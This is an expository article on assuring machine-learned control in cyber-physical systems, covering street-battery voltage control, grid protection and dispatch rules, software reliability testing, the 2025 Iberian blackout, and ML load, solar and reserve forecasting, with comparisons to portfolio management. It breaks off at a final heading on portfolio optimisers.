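# Cyber-physical systems whose behaviour comes from machine learning: electricity grids, portfolio management and the problem of assurance

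## What it means for a system's behaviour to be written or learned

In a cyber-physical system, software measures a physical process and acts on it. Examples include a power grid with its control centre and a car with automatic emergency braking. *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, adds that the computing and physical parts together define the system's behaviour. Code that is harmless on a thick cable may be dangerous on a thin one, so nobody can judge the software separately from the equipment it controls.

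For decades, engineers wrote the rules by which software for cyber-physical systems such as electricity grids made decisions, as formulas, thresholds or optimisation problems. They first used machine learning, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model fits data, to supply forecasts to these written procedures, and later to choose actions directly. Portfolio management, which means deciding what to buy and sell with a pool of money, went through a similar change. In both fields, people used to argue that a system was acceptable by pointing to its written procedure, which is harder to do when the system learned its behaviour from data.

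### The loop, in a grid and in a portfolio

A sensor measures a process, a decision procedure turns the measurement into an action, and an actuator, such as a valve or a battery's power electronics, carries the action out. The process responds and the sensor measures it again. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, includes the environment as a fourth part of this loop. The environment belongs there because each action changes what the next measurement will be. A mistake therefore affects later decisions, which does not happen in a program that sorts photographs.

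A "smart" grid combines digital equipment with the physical network. The US Department of Energy's *2020 Smart Grid System Report* (2022) lists the equipment's functions as sensing, communications, control, computing and data management. Utilities have used digital devices for decades, including automatic generation control, the software that adjusts power stations to hold a grid's frequency. But engineers designed the grid to carry power outwards from large power stations, and a house with solar panels sends power back the other way. Customers often own newer devices such as these panels, so the utility has to coordinate equipment it does not control.

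A portfolio system has the same loop. Its sensors are feeds of prices, trading volumes and the fund's holdings, and its actuator is an order sent to an exchange. The market responds, partly to that order, and new prices come in.

Grids and portfolios differ in whether physical laws determine the outcome of an action. In a grid, the power-flow equations relate the power that each device supplies or draws to the voltage at every point, so an engineer with a decent model of a street's network can compute what an action will do before anyone takes it. The model may be poor, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) warns that the electrical parameters of local networks can be significantly uncertain. No equation gives tomorrow's share price from today's order, because the price depends on what other people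 decide, and some of them decide after seeing the order. A manager can check an order against rules that people made, such as a ban on holding more than 5% of the fund in one company, but can't calculate its outcome from a physical law.

The harms also differ. A bad action on a grid can damage equipment or cut power to a hospital. A bad trade loses money, possibly a lot of it and possibly other people's, but a firm can set aside an amount it is prepared to lose and stop trading when that is gone.

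### Three arrangements

A system maps measurements x to an action u. Under a written rule, u = k(x), where k is a procedure that people specified in advance and can read. The procedure can be complex. Optimal power flow, for example, is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and respect the grid's physical limits. It is far too large to solve by hand, but it counts as a written rule because people chose the objective and every constraint, and anyone can inspect them.

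With a learned input, u = k(x, f(w)), where f is a trained model, w is the data it reads, such as weather observations, and k is still a written rule. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Veith, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Winzent, which schedules power generation and consumption with a deterministic procedure but gets its forecasts from neural networks (models made of layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers). This is a mainstream use. The World Economic Forum's *Energy Transition* (2025) repeats a list from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) of five uses of digital technology in power systems, one of which is forecasting demand and renewable output.

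Learned behaviour is u = p(x), where p is itself trained. Veith and colleagues use the term "neural control" when a neural network replaces the controller in this way. A policy is any mapping from what a controller observes to the action it takes, so k and p are both policies, but with different origins.

In any one situation, a learned rule can be as predictable as a written one. Once training stops, p is a fixed function, and unless its designers let it draw actions at random, the same measurements produce the same action every time. Anyone with a copy can run it to find out what it does in a given situation. But people can't work out what p will do in all situations by reading it, as they could with a written rule.

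Many real systems combine written and learned behaviour. A model may tune the parameters θ of a written rule u = k(x; θ). If training ends before the system goes into use, engineers can print θ out, and the rule is as readable as one they tuned by hand. If a model resets θ every few minutes, the form of the rule still restricts what can happen, but its parameters are learned. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier design in which trained policies choose the target voltage and a hand-designed inner loop handles the rest of the control. A rough test for mixed systems is to hold the written part fixed and see how much of the range of possible actions the trained part can still reach. Standards bodies make finer distinctions where AI enters a safety function.

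### One battery, three ways

Take a street with many solar roofs and one shared battery. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, and the battery has to keep the street between 0.95 and 1.05. On a sunny noon the roofs produce more than the houses use, power flows back towards the substation, and the voltage rises. Charging the battery absorbs some of that power and brings the voltage down. (On dark evenings the voltage sags and the battery has to discharge. The reasoning is the same with the signs reversed.)

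The written rule charges the battery at u = 2000 × (v − 1.03) kilowatts when the voltage v is above 1.03, which is 20 kW for each 0.01 of excess, and at zero otherwise. Suppose that every 20 kW of charging lowers the street's voltage by 0.005. An engineer can then solve the two relations together and find that the battery always removes a third of the excess over 1.03. A noon voltage that would have reached 1.06 settles at 1.05, with the battery charging at 40 kW. So the upper limit holds as long as the voltage without the battery would never pass 1.06 and the battery has room left. Anyone with the voltage reading and the formula can predict what the battery will do, and the engineer can work out when the rule will fail before anybody installs it.

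The forecast affects whether the battery has room to charge. Suppose the battery holds 200 kWh. Each evening a trained model uses weather data to predict how much energy the rule will need to absorb the next day, and a written step discharges the battery overnight until that much capacity is free. If the model predicts 40 kWh and the day turns out cloudless, charging at 40 kW fills the battery in an hour and the voltage climbs back to 1.06. Anyone can still work out the charging rate from the voltage and the free capacity, but finding tomorrow's free capacity requires running the model. The engineer can nevertheless bound the effect of a bad forecast. The forecast changes only the free capacity, which stays between 0 and 200 kWh, and the worst value leaves the street's noon voltage where it would be without a battery.

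In the last version, a network sets the charging rate directly from all the measurements: the voltage at every house, the output of every roof, the battery's charge, the temperature and the time. This could well work better. The network might start charging at 1.01 on a bright morning, or hold back at 1.04 because cloud is coming. It might also discharge at 1.05, which is the wrong thing to do, and nothing in its form rules that out. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it on one complete set of readings and see what it does, but nobody can try every possible set, because even ten readings with 100 possible values each make 10²⁰ combinations.

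Wrong-way actions do occur in experiments. Wang and colleagues trained policies to control solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, on three simulated networks with Portuguese consumption data and Belgian solar data. They compared one of these policies with optimal power flow and with droop control, a written rule like the battery's that sets the response to a voltage deviation along a straight line or a few joined ones. The learned policy mostly behaved like droop control. On the winter test day in the largest network, which had 322 nodes, it acted in the opposite direction to the one desired, and both the voltage deviation and the power losses rose. The researchers suspect that a policy shared across the seasons may have generalised too far. If a droop rule acted in the wrong direction, one could look for the cause in the sign of its slope.

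### Training, rewards and unfamiliar conditions

A forecasting model is easier to train than a battery controller because the developers have past weather records and the solar output that followed each one. A program adjusts the model's numbers step by step to reduce the gap between its predictions and the recorded output. There is no similar record of the right charging rates for a battery, so reinforcement learning instead trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The training program tries a charging rate, usually in a simulator, which returns the new voltage and a reward. The program then adjusts the policy to favour actions that earned more. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third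 as much as an immediate one.

An experiment similar to the street battery suggests that the reward the designers write does not take the place of a readable specification, even when the reward itself is easy to read. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) simulated electric cars at charging hubs on a standard test network of 34 nodes. The policy earned 10 points at each step if every voltage was between 0.95 and 1.05, and lost one point for every 0.01 by which any node was outside that range.

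With five hubs and mild load, the average voltage was too low for 13 hours of the day without control, and both the trained policy and a droop rule cut this to zero. Under heavy load, it was too low for 17 hours without control, 2 with the droop rule and 15 with the trained policy. The heavy day peaked at three times the base load and training had sampled up to four times, so the size of the load does not explain the gap. The abstract describes the policy's voltage recovery under heavy load as within 10% of the baseline, but this is not close, because the whole permitted band is only 0.10 wide. One simulated network cannot settle how good reinforcement learning is, but this one shows that people can read a reward in full and still not know what the policy will do.

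Even the exact form of the reward has effects that are hard to predict. In 2021 experiments, Wang and colleagues (a different group) tested three penalty shapes for leaving the same voltage range, and a different shape worked best on each of the three networks.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. If ten households on the street buy electric cars, combinations of readings appear that the training data never contained, even if each single reading looks ordinary. Li and colleagues treat "no distribution shift" as an assumption. An analysis establishes a property of a model together with its training data, and that property carries over to the real installation only if the assumptions hold there. Written rules rest on assumptions too. The figure of 0.005 per 20 kW stops being true when the utility replaces the cable, but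 an engineer can name that assumption and measure it. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers and found that researchers rarely stated the ones about neural components explicitly.

### What the specification was for

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. One way to set it out is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, contrast safety cases with the older practice of showing that the developers followed an approved process. A safety case has to present evidence about the system the developers built.

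For the battery with its written rule, the top claim might be that the street's voltage stays below 1.05. The supporting evidence would include the calculation above, a measurement of how far 20 kW lowers the voltage, a code review to confirm that the software computes the right line, and a test on site. Nearly all of this evidence refers to k. More generally, Veith and colleagues say that engineers use a formal specification both to reason about a system and to verify that the implementation follows it. Without k, the calculation can't be done, and a reviewer who reads the network's code finds only multiplications and additions.

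Rueß and Burton observe that current certification regimes require correct and complete specifications before operation, whereas data specify what a learned component should do. The data specify this only for the inputs they contain, and training determines what the component does for other inputs.

The limits of 0.95 and 1.05 are still a readable specification when a learned controller sets the charging rate, but there is no longer a written procedure from which to show that the limits will be met. Portfolio managers could never do much of this reasoning, even with written rules. "Lose no more than 10% this year" is a clear limit, but no written trading rule could guarantee it.

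*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda concerned mainly with vehicles, drones and robots, argues that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely under distribution shift. It proposes surrounding the model with parts that people can specify and check, instead of treating the model as the trusted core. One such part is a simpler verified controller that takes over when a monitor detects trouble. On the street, the one-line rule could be the controller that takes over from the network. Somebody would still have to write down which charging rates are safe in which conditions, and when the rule should take over, and the paper lists specification engineering as an unsolved problem. This leaves open what could replace a readable specification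 when no one can read what the battery will do.

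## Control by written rules, and how it was assured

Grid operators built up their written rules in layers, each working on its own timescale, from hundredths of a second to hours. These layers still run in grids that have since added machine learning, and people compare the evidence for a learned controller with the evidence for these layers.

### From relays to optimal power flow

Protection is the fastest layer. A protection relay measures the current or voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker if the reading stays past a threshold for longer than a set delay, which may be zero. Engineers choose the settings to protect the equipment behind the relay. If the voltage at a solar farm goes too high, its relay disconnects the farm, even if the rest of the grid needs the power.

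Generators respond to a shortage of power within seconds. On an alternating-current grid the large generators turn in step, and when customers use more power than the stations produce, they all slow down together and the frequency (nominally 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe) falls. Every station can therefore detect the shortage without a message from a control room. With a droop setting of 5%, a generator would move through its whole range of output if the frequency fell by 5%, which is 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, so a fall of 0.1 Hz makes a 600 MW generator add 20 MW. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency low, because the extra output lasts only as long as the deviation does.

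Automatic generation control makes up the rest over the following minutes. An interconnected grid consists of control areas, each with one operator responsible for its balance. Every few seconds the operator's software computes the area control error:

ACE = (actual − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

B expresses how strongly the area responds to changes in frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. It is negative by convention, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. Suppose an area exports 40 MW less than scheduled, B is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 59.98 Hz against a scheduled 60. The first term is −40 MW. The second is 10 × (−50) × (−0.02) = 10 MW, and subtracting it gives an error of −50 MW. The area's power stations must produce 50 MW more, 40 to restore the exports and 10 as the area's share of raising the frequency.

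The frequency term also stops one area from undoing the help it gives another. If a neighbour loses a power station and the frequency falls to 59.98 Hz, droop makes this area's generators add about 10 MW, which flows out as extra exports. The first term is now +10, the second is still 10, and the error is zero. The software therefore does not cut the extra output, and only the neighbour has to replace the lost station's power. An engineer can show this with pen and paper for a disturbance of any size, provided that B matches the generators' actual response.

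Slower software calculates which stations should run and at what level. Economic dispatch finds the cheapest set of outputs that meets demand and keeps each generator within its limits. Optimal power flow also requires that the power-flow equations hold at every node of the network, and that every line and voltage stay within its limits.

Suppose a city uses 300 MW. A distant plant can supply all of it at $20 per MWh over two identical lines, but each line can carry only 140 MW. A plant in the city charges $50 per MWh. Economic dispatch does not account for line limits, so it buys all the power from the distant plant, for $6,000 an hour. Optimal power flow includes the limits, so it buys 280 MW from the distant plant and 20 MW from the city plant, which raises the cost to $6,600 an hour.

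Operators also apply a security rule, usually written N-1: the grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. If one of the two lines failed, the other would have to carry 280 MW, twice its limit, and its relay would disconnect it too. The operator therefore imports only 140 MW and buys 160 MW in the city, for a total of $10,800 an hour. This precaution adds $4,200 an hour, and anyone can work out what protection it provides.

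### Markowitz's rule for portfolios

Harry Markowitz gave portfolio management a rule of the same form in his 1952 paper *Portfolio Selection*. He split the task into forming beliefs about how securities will perform and choosing a portfolio in the light of those beliefs, and his rule covers only the choice. The beliefs consist of an expected return μᵢ for each security i and a covariance σᵢⱼ for each pair, which measures how far the two tend to move together. If wᵢ is the share of the money in security i, the rule is to

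minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ ≥ the target return and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

The double sum is the variance of the portfolio's return, which serves as the measure of risk. Managers usually add their own constraints, such as the 5% ceiling on any one company.

Suppose two shares each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.25. Putting half the money in each gives the same expected return as putting it all in one, but lowers the standard deviation to 15.8%, the lowest of any split.

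A reviewer of a mean-variance program can read the objective and every constraint, rerun the optimisation on the same inputs and confirm that the orders match the result. These checks do not establish whether the estimates of return (μ) and volatility (σ) will hold next year. Small errors in those estimates can greatly change the portfolio weights, so a correctly implemented program can still lose a third of the money.

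### The usual evidence for a written rule

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts power grid control among safety-critical systems, along with flight control and reactor control, and describes how engineers usually assure them. They begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the system could do harm and estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be. The combined risk must fall below a tolerable level. That level depends on what regulators and the public will accept, so engineers cannot calculate it by themselves.

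One hazard for the street battery of the previous section is a voltage sensor stuck at 1.00, which would leave the battery idle at noon on a sunny day. The engineer might require the controller to compare the readings of two sensors and raise an alarm when they differ by more than 0.01. A programmer turns the requirement into a few lines of code, a colleague reviews them, and someone tests the result by disconnecting a sensor. In this arrangement, which engineers call the V-model, each requirement on the way down to the code has a matching test on the way back up.

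The engineer would also calculate a stability margin, the factor by which the rule's effect could grow before the loop oscillated indefinitely. Suppose the battery sets its charging rate once a second from the voltage a second earlier. As before, each 0.01 of excess over 1.03 makes the battery lower the voltage by 0.005. A noon voltage of 1.06 then moves to 1.045, 1.0525 and 1.04875, and eventually settles at 1.05. If each kilowatt moved the voltage twice as far, the voltage would alternate between 1.06 and 1.03 indefinitely. The rule therefore has a margin of two, so it remains stable as long as the battery's actual effect is less than twice the engineer's estimate.

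IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limit depends on which of four safety integrity levels (SILs) the function must meet. A function that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 10⁵ hours at SIL 1, and the limit becomes ten times stricter with each level, reaching one per 10⁸ hours at SIL 4. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit applies to the chance of failure each time it is needed, and runs from 1 in 10 at SIL 1 to 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. The National Academies give traffic lights as an example of a system that could need SIL 1, and fly-by-wire flight control as one that would need SIL 4.

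Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that the standard, oddly, sets a failure rate for the safety function but does not require developers to demonstrate the corresponding rate for the software. It recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated the rate to an assessor.

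### How far testing can go

A short calculation shows why so few developers manage it. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−rt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a failure-free run that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of completing. Setting e^(−rt) = 0.05 gives t = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the hours for the limits in IEC 61508, and the last column converts them to years.

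| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

A hundred copies running side by side would cut the SIL 3 figure to 34 years, if they all met representative conditions and none failed.

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. Even if they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

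They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but at ten inputs a second the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

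Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that acts rarely and runs fast. If a program makes one decision a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough for the same target. A portfolio rule that trades monthly seems to fit this exception, but the test inputs would have to follow the same distribution as the markets it will trade in, and nobody has a source of such inputs. A tester also has to know which outputs are wrong, which is hard because a trade that loses money may still have been reasonable.

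The need for matching inputs limits every version of the calculation. Ladkin and Littlewood say that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test record, and that close similarity is not enough. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when one particular combination of inputs puts it into a hidden maintenance mode. A long record of normal operation would never contain that combination. If a new installation occasionally produces it, the software occasionally fails, although the two sets of inputs differ in only one respect.

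In another of their cases, developers assured the assessors that the software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

Testing could therefore support only modest claims. For stronger claims, engineers relied on understanding the design, though Ladkin and Littlewood think that knowing how software works inside rarely, if ever, establishes the required integrity by itself. But a written rule did give engineers a formula to reason from, as with the street battery, and a few tests could then check the formula's assumptions.

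### Written rules in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts the number of people affected at about 55 million, including some in France. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) concludes that the blackout had no single root cause but resulted from a combination of factors, most of them related to voltage control. Several of the factors it lists are written rules that worked as intended, and none is a learned controller.

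The most important of these rules concerned reactive power, which flows back and forth between an alternating-current grid and the equipment on it, alongside the power that does useful work. Injecting reactive power at a point on the grid raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so equipment has to absorb it near where the voltage is too high.

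Spanish wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, which means they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. The think tank Agora Energiewende traces this practice to a royal decree of 2014. The formula is Q = −κP, where P is the plant's output and Q is its reactive power, negative when the plant absorbs. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that κ is about 0.2 at a power factor of 0.98. A plant producing 100 MW then absorbs about 20 megavars, the unit of reactive power, and at 50 MW it absorbs about 10. Voltage does not appear in the formula, so unlike the street battery, these plants did not absorb more when the voltage rose.

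Half an hour before the collapse, the grid had begun to oscillate. Operators followed a protocol agreed between the Spanish and French companies. It included reconnecting lines and reducing exports. ENTSO-E reports that this damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, though not beyond the operating range. Then, in the 48 seconds from 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under the formula, they also absorbed about 100 megavars less while the voltage was climbing.

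At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada. According to Albustami and Taha, the generators connected through it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars, and the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, well below the Spanish limit of 435 kV. Losing that absorption raised the voltage at other plants, and their relays disconnected 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later and another 928 MW across several provinces almost immediately after that. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe.

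Automatic load shedding then began to disconnect customers, the standard remedy when generation falls short and the frequency drops. According to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the full report, the scheme worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, but excess voltage caused this collapse. Bialek adds that disconnecting customers tended to raise the voltage further, because their equipment had been absorbing reactive power as well.

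Failures to follow the rules or to act in time also contributed. ENTSO-E found that some conventional power stations had not kept their reactive power close enough to the required value, and that many relay settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

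According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Those reserves could have come from several sources, so the findings do not show that a different formula for renewable plants would by itself have prevented the blackout. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that the panel could not determine why some plants disconnected because there were gaps in the data.

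The findings support the claim that a rule can be readable and correctly carried out by equipment, yet still make a dangerous situation worse. Each rule was simple on its own, and an engineer could state in one sentence what a relay or a fixed power factor would do. The cascade came from many of these rules acting on the same voltage, much as readable trading rules have amplified falls in stock markets.

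The routine security checks were poorly suited to finding such a cascade. Albustami and Taha explain that real-time software for checking the loss of each element computes the flows and transmission voltages expected once the grid has settled. But overvoltage relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on its local network, and they can act before the grid settles. Albustami and Taha's method predicts the voltage at each relay, second by second, after a disturbance. On four standard test grids and a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the relays' time window. The method needs the relay settings, or at least bounds on them, and in Spain some of those settings did not match the requirements.

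Readability did help people find the fault in the power-factor rule. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the renewable plants were technically able to help control voltage but that nobody required them to. The Spanish operator had already identified the shortfall and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Spain revised the procedure on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, and the trade site pv Europe reported that full implementation would take several more months.

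## Machine learning as a forecast for fixed rules, from the 1990s

A large, cold power station can take hours to start, so operators must decide a day ahead which stations will run. Economic dispatch and optimal power flow therefore need a forecast of demand, which engineers call load. In the 1990s, dozens of North American utilities began using neural networks to make this forecast, without changing the written rules that used it.

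### Load forecasting with ANNSTLF

Southern Methodist University in Dallas built ANNSTLF (Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster) for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that American utilities fund. *Hourly load forecasting using artificial neural networks*, EPRI's 1995 final report on the project, describes a program that ran on a PC under MS-DOS. Each utility first trained the program on its own records of hourly load and weather. Each day the program used the previous day's load and weather, plus hourly forecasts of temperature and humidity, to predict the load up to a week ahead. If the utility had only the forecast highs and lows for the coming days, a separate network estimated the hourly temperatures.

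The developers split the relation between load and weather into weekly, daily and hourly trends, and built a module of several small networks for each trend. They trained the networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much each number in a network contributed to the error. Adaptive filters then combined the modules' outputs into one forecast.

EPRI reports forecast errors of 2 to 4%, depending on the utility. Twenty utilities had installed the program by 1995, and *ANNSTLF* (Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam, 1998) reports 35 across the United States and Canada. *An adaptive modular artificial neural network hourly load forecaster*, a journal article from the same project, reports that the program outperformed the utilities' other forecasting packages in live use. That assessment is the developers' own, but the program's spread to 35 utilities suggests that customers also found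 it useful.

ANNSTLF also kept adjusting its networks' parameters after installation in response to its latest errors, so an acceptance test applied only to the version tested that day. Utilities could tolerate this because they could compare each forecast with the metered load a day later.

A load forecast can be no better than the weather forecast it relies on. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, told Power Magazine that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can mean a difference of about 100 MW in the power it needs, which can cost up to $100,000 an hour on the coldest day. According to Utility Dive, the utility announced in September 2026 that it would use WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather model, to improve its load forecasts. One trained model will then supply the input to another, but so far the improvement is only expected.

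### Forecasting wind and sun

Wind and solar power made supply uncertain as well as demand. The power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so over much of a turbine's range a 10% error in forecast speed becomes an error of about 33% in output. Turbines shut down in storms to avoid damage, so a wind farm can go from full output to zero. The national operator sees rooftop solar mainly as a fall in demand, so when cloud arrives unexpectedly, demand is higher than forecast.

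The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity grid, has published measured results for Quartz Solar, a machine-learning forecast of solar generation that it developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix. According to NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), a neural network uses weather forecasts, satellite images and recent solar output to predict generation up to six hours ahead for each point where the national network feeds a local one. For longer horizons, the tool uses gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

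Quartz's errors were 38% and 39% lower than those of the two forecasts NESO had been using. One of those forecasts missed by 1 GW on 23% of days, compared with 5% for Quartz. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting* claims that Quartz is 2.8 times more accurate than the previous tools, but in NESO's report that figure applies only to forecasts up to two hours ahead. It comes from an early test on 2021 data, in which the average error fell from 650 MW to 233 MW.

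The forecast has been on a large screen in the control room for more than two years. NESO says it is available over 99.5% of the time, which still allows for up to about 44 hours a year without it, so the control room needs a backup forecast. Some of the ordinary code around the model also broke on a leap day.

EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* describes a trial in which nine companies forecast the output of four solar sites for three months. Their accuracy varied widely, so a utility needs to test a model at its own sites, however well the model performed in Britain.

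### When a forecast error exceeds the reserve

Operators cover forecast errors with reserve, generating capacity they can call on at short notice. Suppose the forecast load is 40 GW and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5%, or 600 MW. A reserve of three standard deviations, or 1,800 MW, leaves a 0.13% chance that load exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve. If that happens, the generators cannot add more output, the frequency keeps falling, and the operator has to find emergency power or disconnect customers.

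On a day with unusual weather, the standard deviation might double to 1,200 MW. The same reserve would then cover 1.5 standard deviations, and the chance of a shortfall would rise about fiftyfold, to 6.7%.

Days like this hardly affect the average error. If the error doubles on one day in 50, its mean size over the year rises by 2%, from 479 MW to 488 MW. But the overall chance of a shortfall doubles to 0.27%, and half of all shortfalls happen on those days. A utility that compared two forecasting models by their average error over the year could easily pick the one that leads to more shortfalls.

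NESO's records show the same pattern. Its *End-Scheme Incentives Report* (2025) lists the sizes of its day-ahead demand errors in March 2025, England's sunniest March in 116 years of records. The errors averaged 853 MW in size. The last column below gives the number of half-hours expected if the errors had followed a normal distribution centred on zero with that mean size.

| Error greater than | Half-hours in March 2025 (of 1,486) | Expected under a normal distribution |
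|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 443 | 520 |
| 1,500 MW | 275 | 239 |
| 2,000 MW | 161 | 91 |
| 2,500 MW | 76 | 29 |
| 3,000 MW | 37 | 7 |

Errors above 3,000 MW were about five times as common as the normal distribution predicts, so a reserve calculated as above would have been too small more often than its designers intended.

The following year was similar. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) gives a mean demand error of 682 MW for 2025–26, against a five-year average of 628 MW. On 29 March 2026 the mean error was 2,094 MW and the largest was 5.5 GW. Solar output peaked at 4.1 GW that day, down from 10.8 GW the day before. NESO names errors in day-ahead solar forecasts as the largest contributor to its demand errors. It is still rebuilding its national demand models with machine learning, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the new models will perform.

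In June 2026 a heatwave raised the mean error in demand forecasts to 922 MW, against a five-year average of 546 MW, although wind forecasts were better than usual. NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) also records that the operator issued margin notices, which warn the market that spare capacity is tight. NESO says the system ran reliably throughout. It has held back its June security figures until two inquiries finish. One is an outside investigation of whistleblower allegations about its decisions and record-keeping, and the other is a heatwave analysis ordered by the regulator, Ofgem. Nobody has yet published how much forecasting errors contributed to the strain.

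### Learning how much reserve to hold

An operator could hold more reserve on days when the forecast is likely to be poor. The British operator used to revise its reserve levels twice a year, using statistics of past errors. Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, built a prototype that recommends a level for each half-hour of the next day. They added up the errors in demand, wind, interconnectors (the cables to neighbouring countries) and other generation, and trained gradient-boosted trees to predict a level that this total would exceed in only one half-hour in 365, or 48 half-hours a year. An error larger than the reserve need not cause a blackout, since the control room can often buy more power nearer the time.

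A common way to train a model to predict such a level is to penalise low predictions more heavily than high ones. The program adds 0.997 penalty points for every megawatt by which the actual error exceeds the prediction, and 0.003 points for every megawatt by which it falls short. The penalty per megawatt is 332 times as large when the prediction is too low, so training raises the prediction until only about 0.3% of errors exceed it.

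At a lead time of four hours, the prototype produced fewer shortfalls than the existing method, and both the average and the largest shortfall were smaller. Each recommendation came with SHAP values, which show how many megawatts each input, such as the forecast wind speed, contributed to the prediction. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that control engineers received these explanations well. The explanations help an engineer see why a recommendation is high, but the recommendation can still be wrong.

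There is least evidence about the rare events that reserve is meant to cover. The data ran from January 2018 to September 2021, about 65,700 half-hours, and one in 365 of those is only about 180. Many of the 180 were probably consecutive half-hours on the same afternoons, so there were probably fewer separate events.

Learning the reserve also makes it depend on the forecasts whose errors it is meant to cover. A fixed reserve stays the same when the weather forecast is wrong, but if a model sets the reserve from that forecast, a mistaken prediction of a clear, calm day can increase the error in the demand forecast and reduce the reserve at the same time.

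A grid operator can use a better forecast to cut costs rather than to make the grid safer. NESO estimates that adding the Quartz forecast to the reserve model would let it hold up to 96 MW less reserve in each half-hour, saving up to £30 million a year. Because the target stays fixed at one shortfall in 365 half-hours, the gain in accuracy lowers costs and leaves the risk unchanged. *Dynamic reserve data driven and market based uncertainty management for grid operations* (2026) describes a similar scheme at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. Trained models there forecast the uncertainty, and that forecast determines how much reserve the market must provide.

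### How a portfolio optimiser magnifies errors

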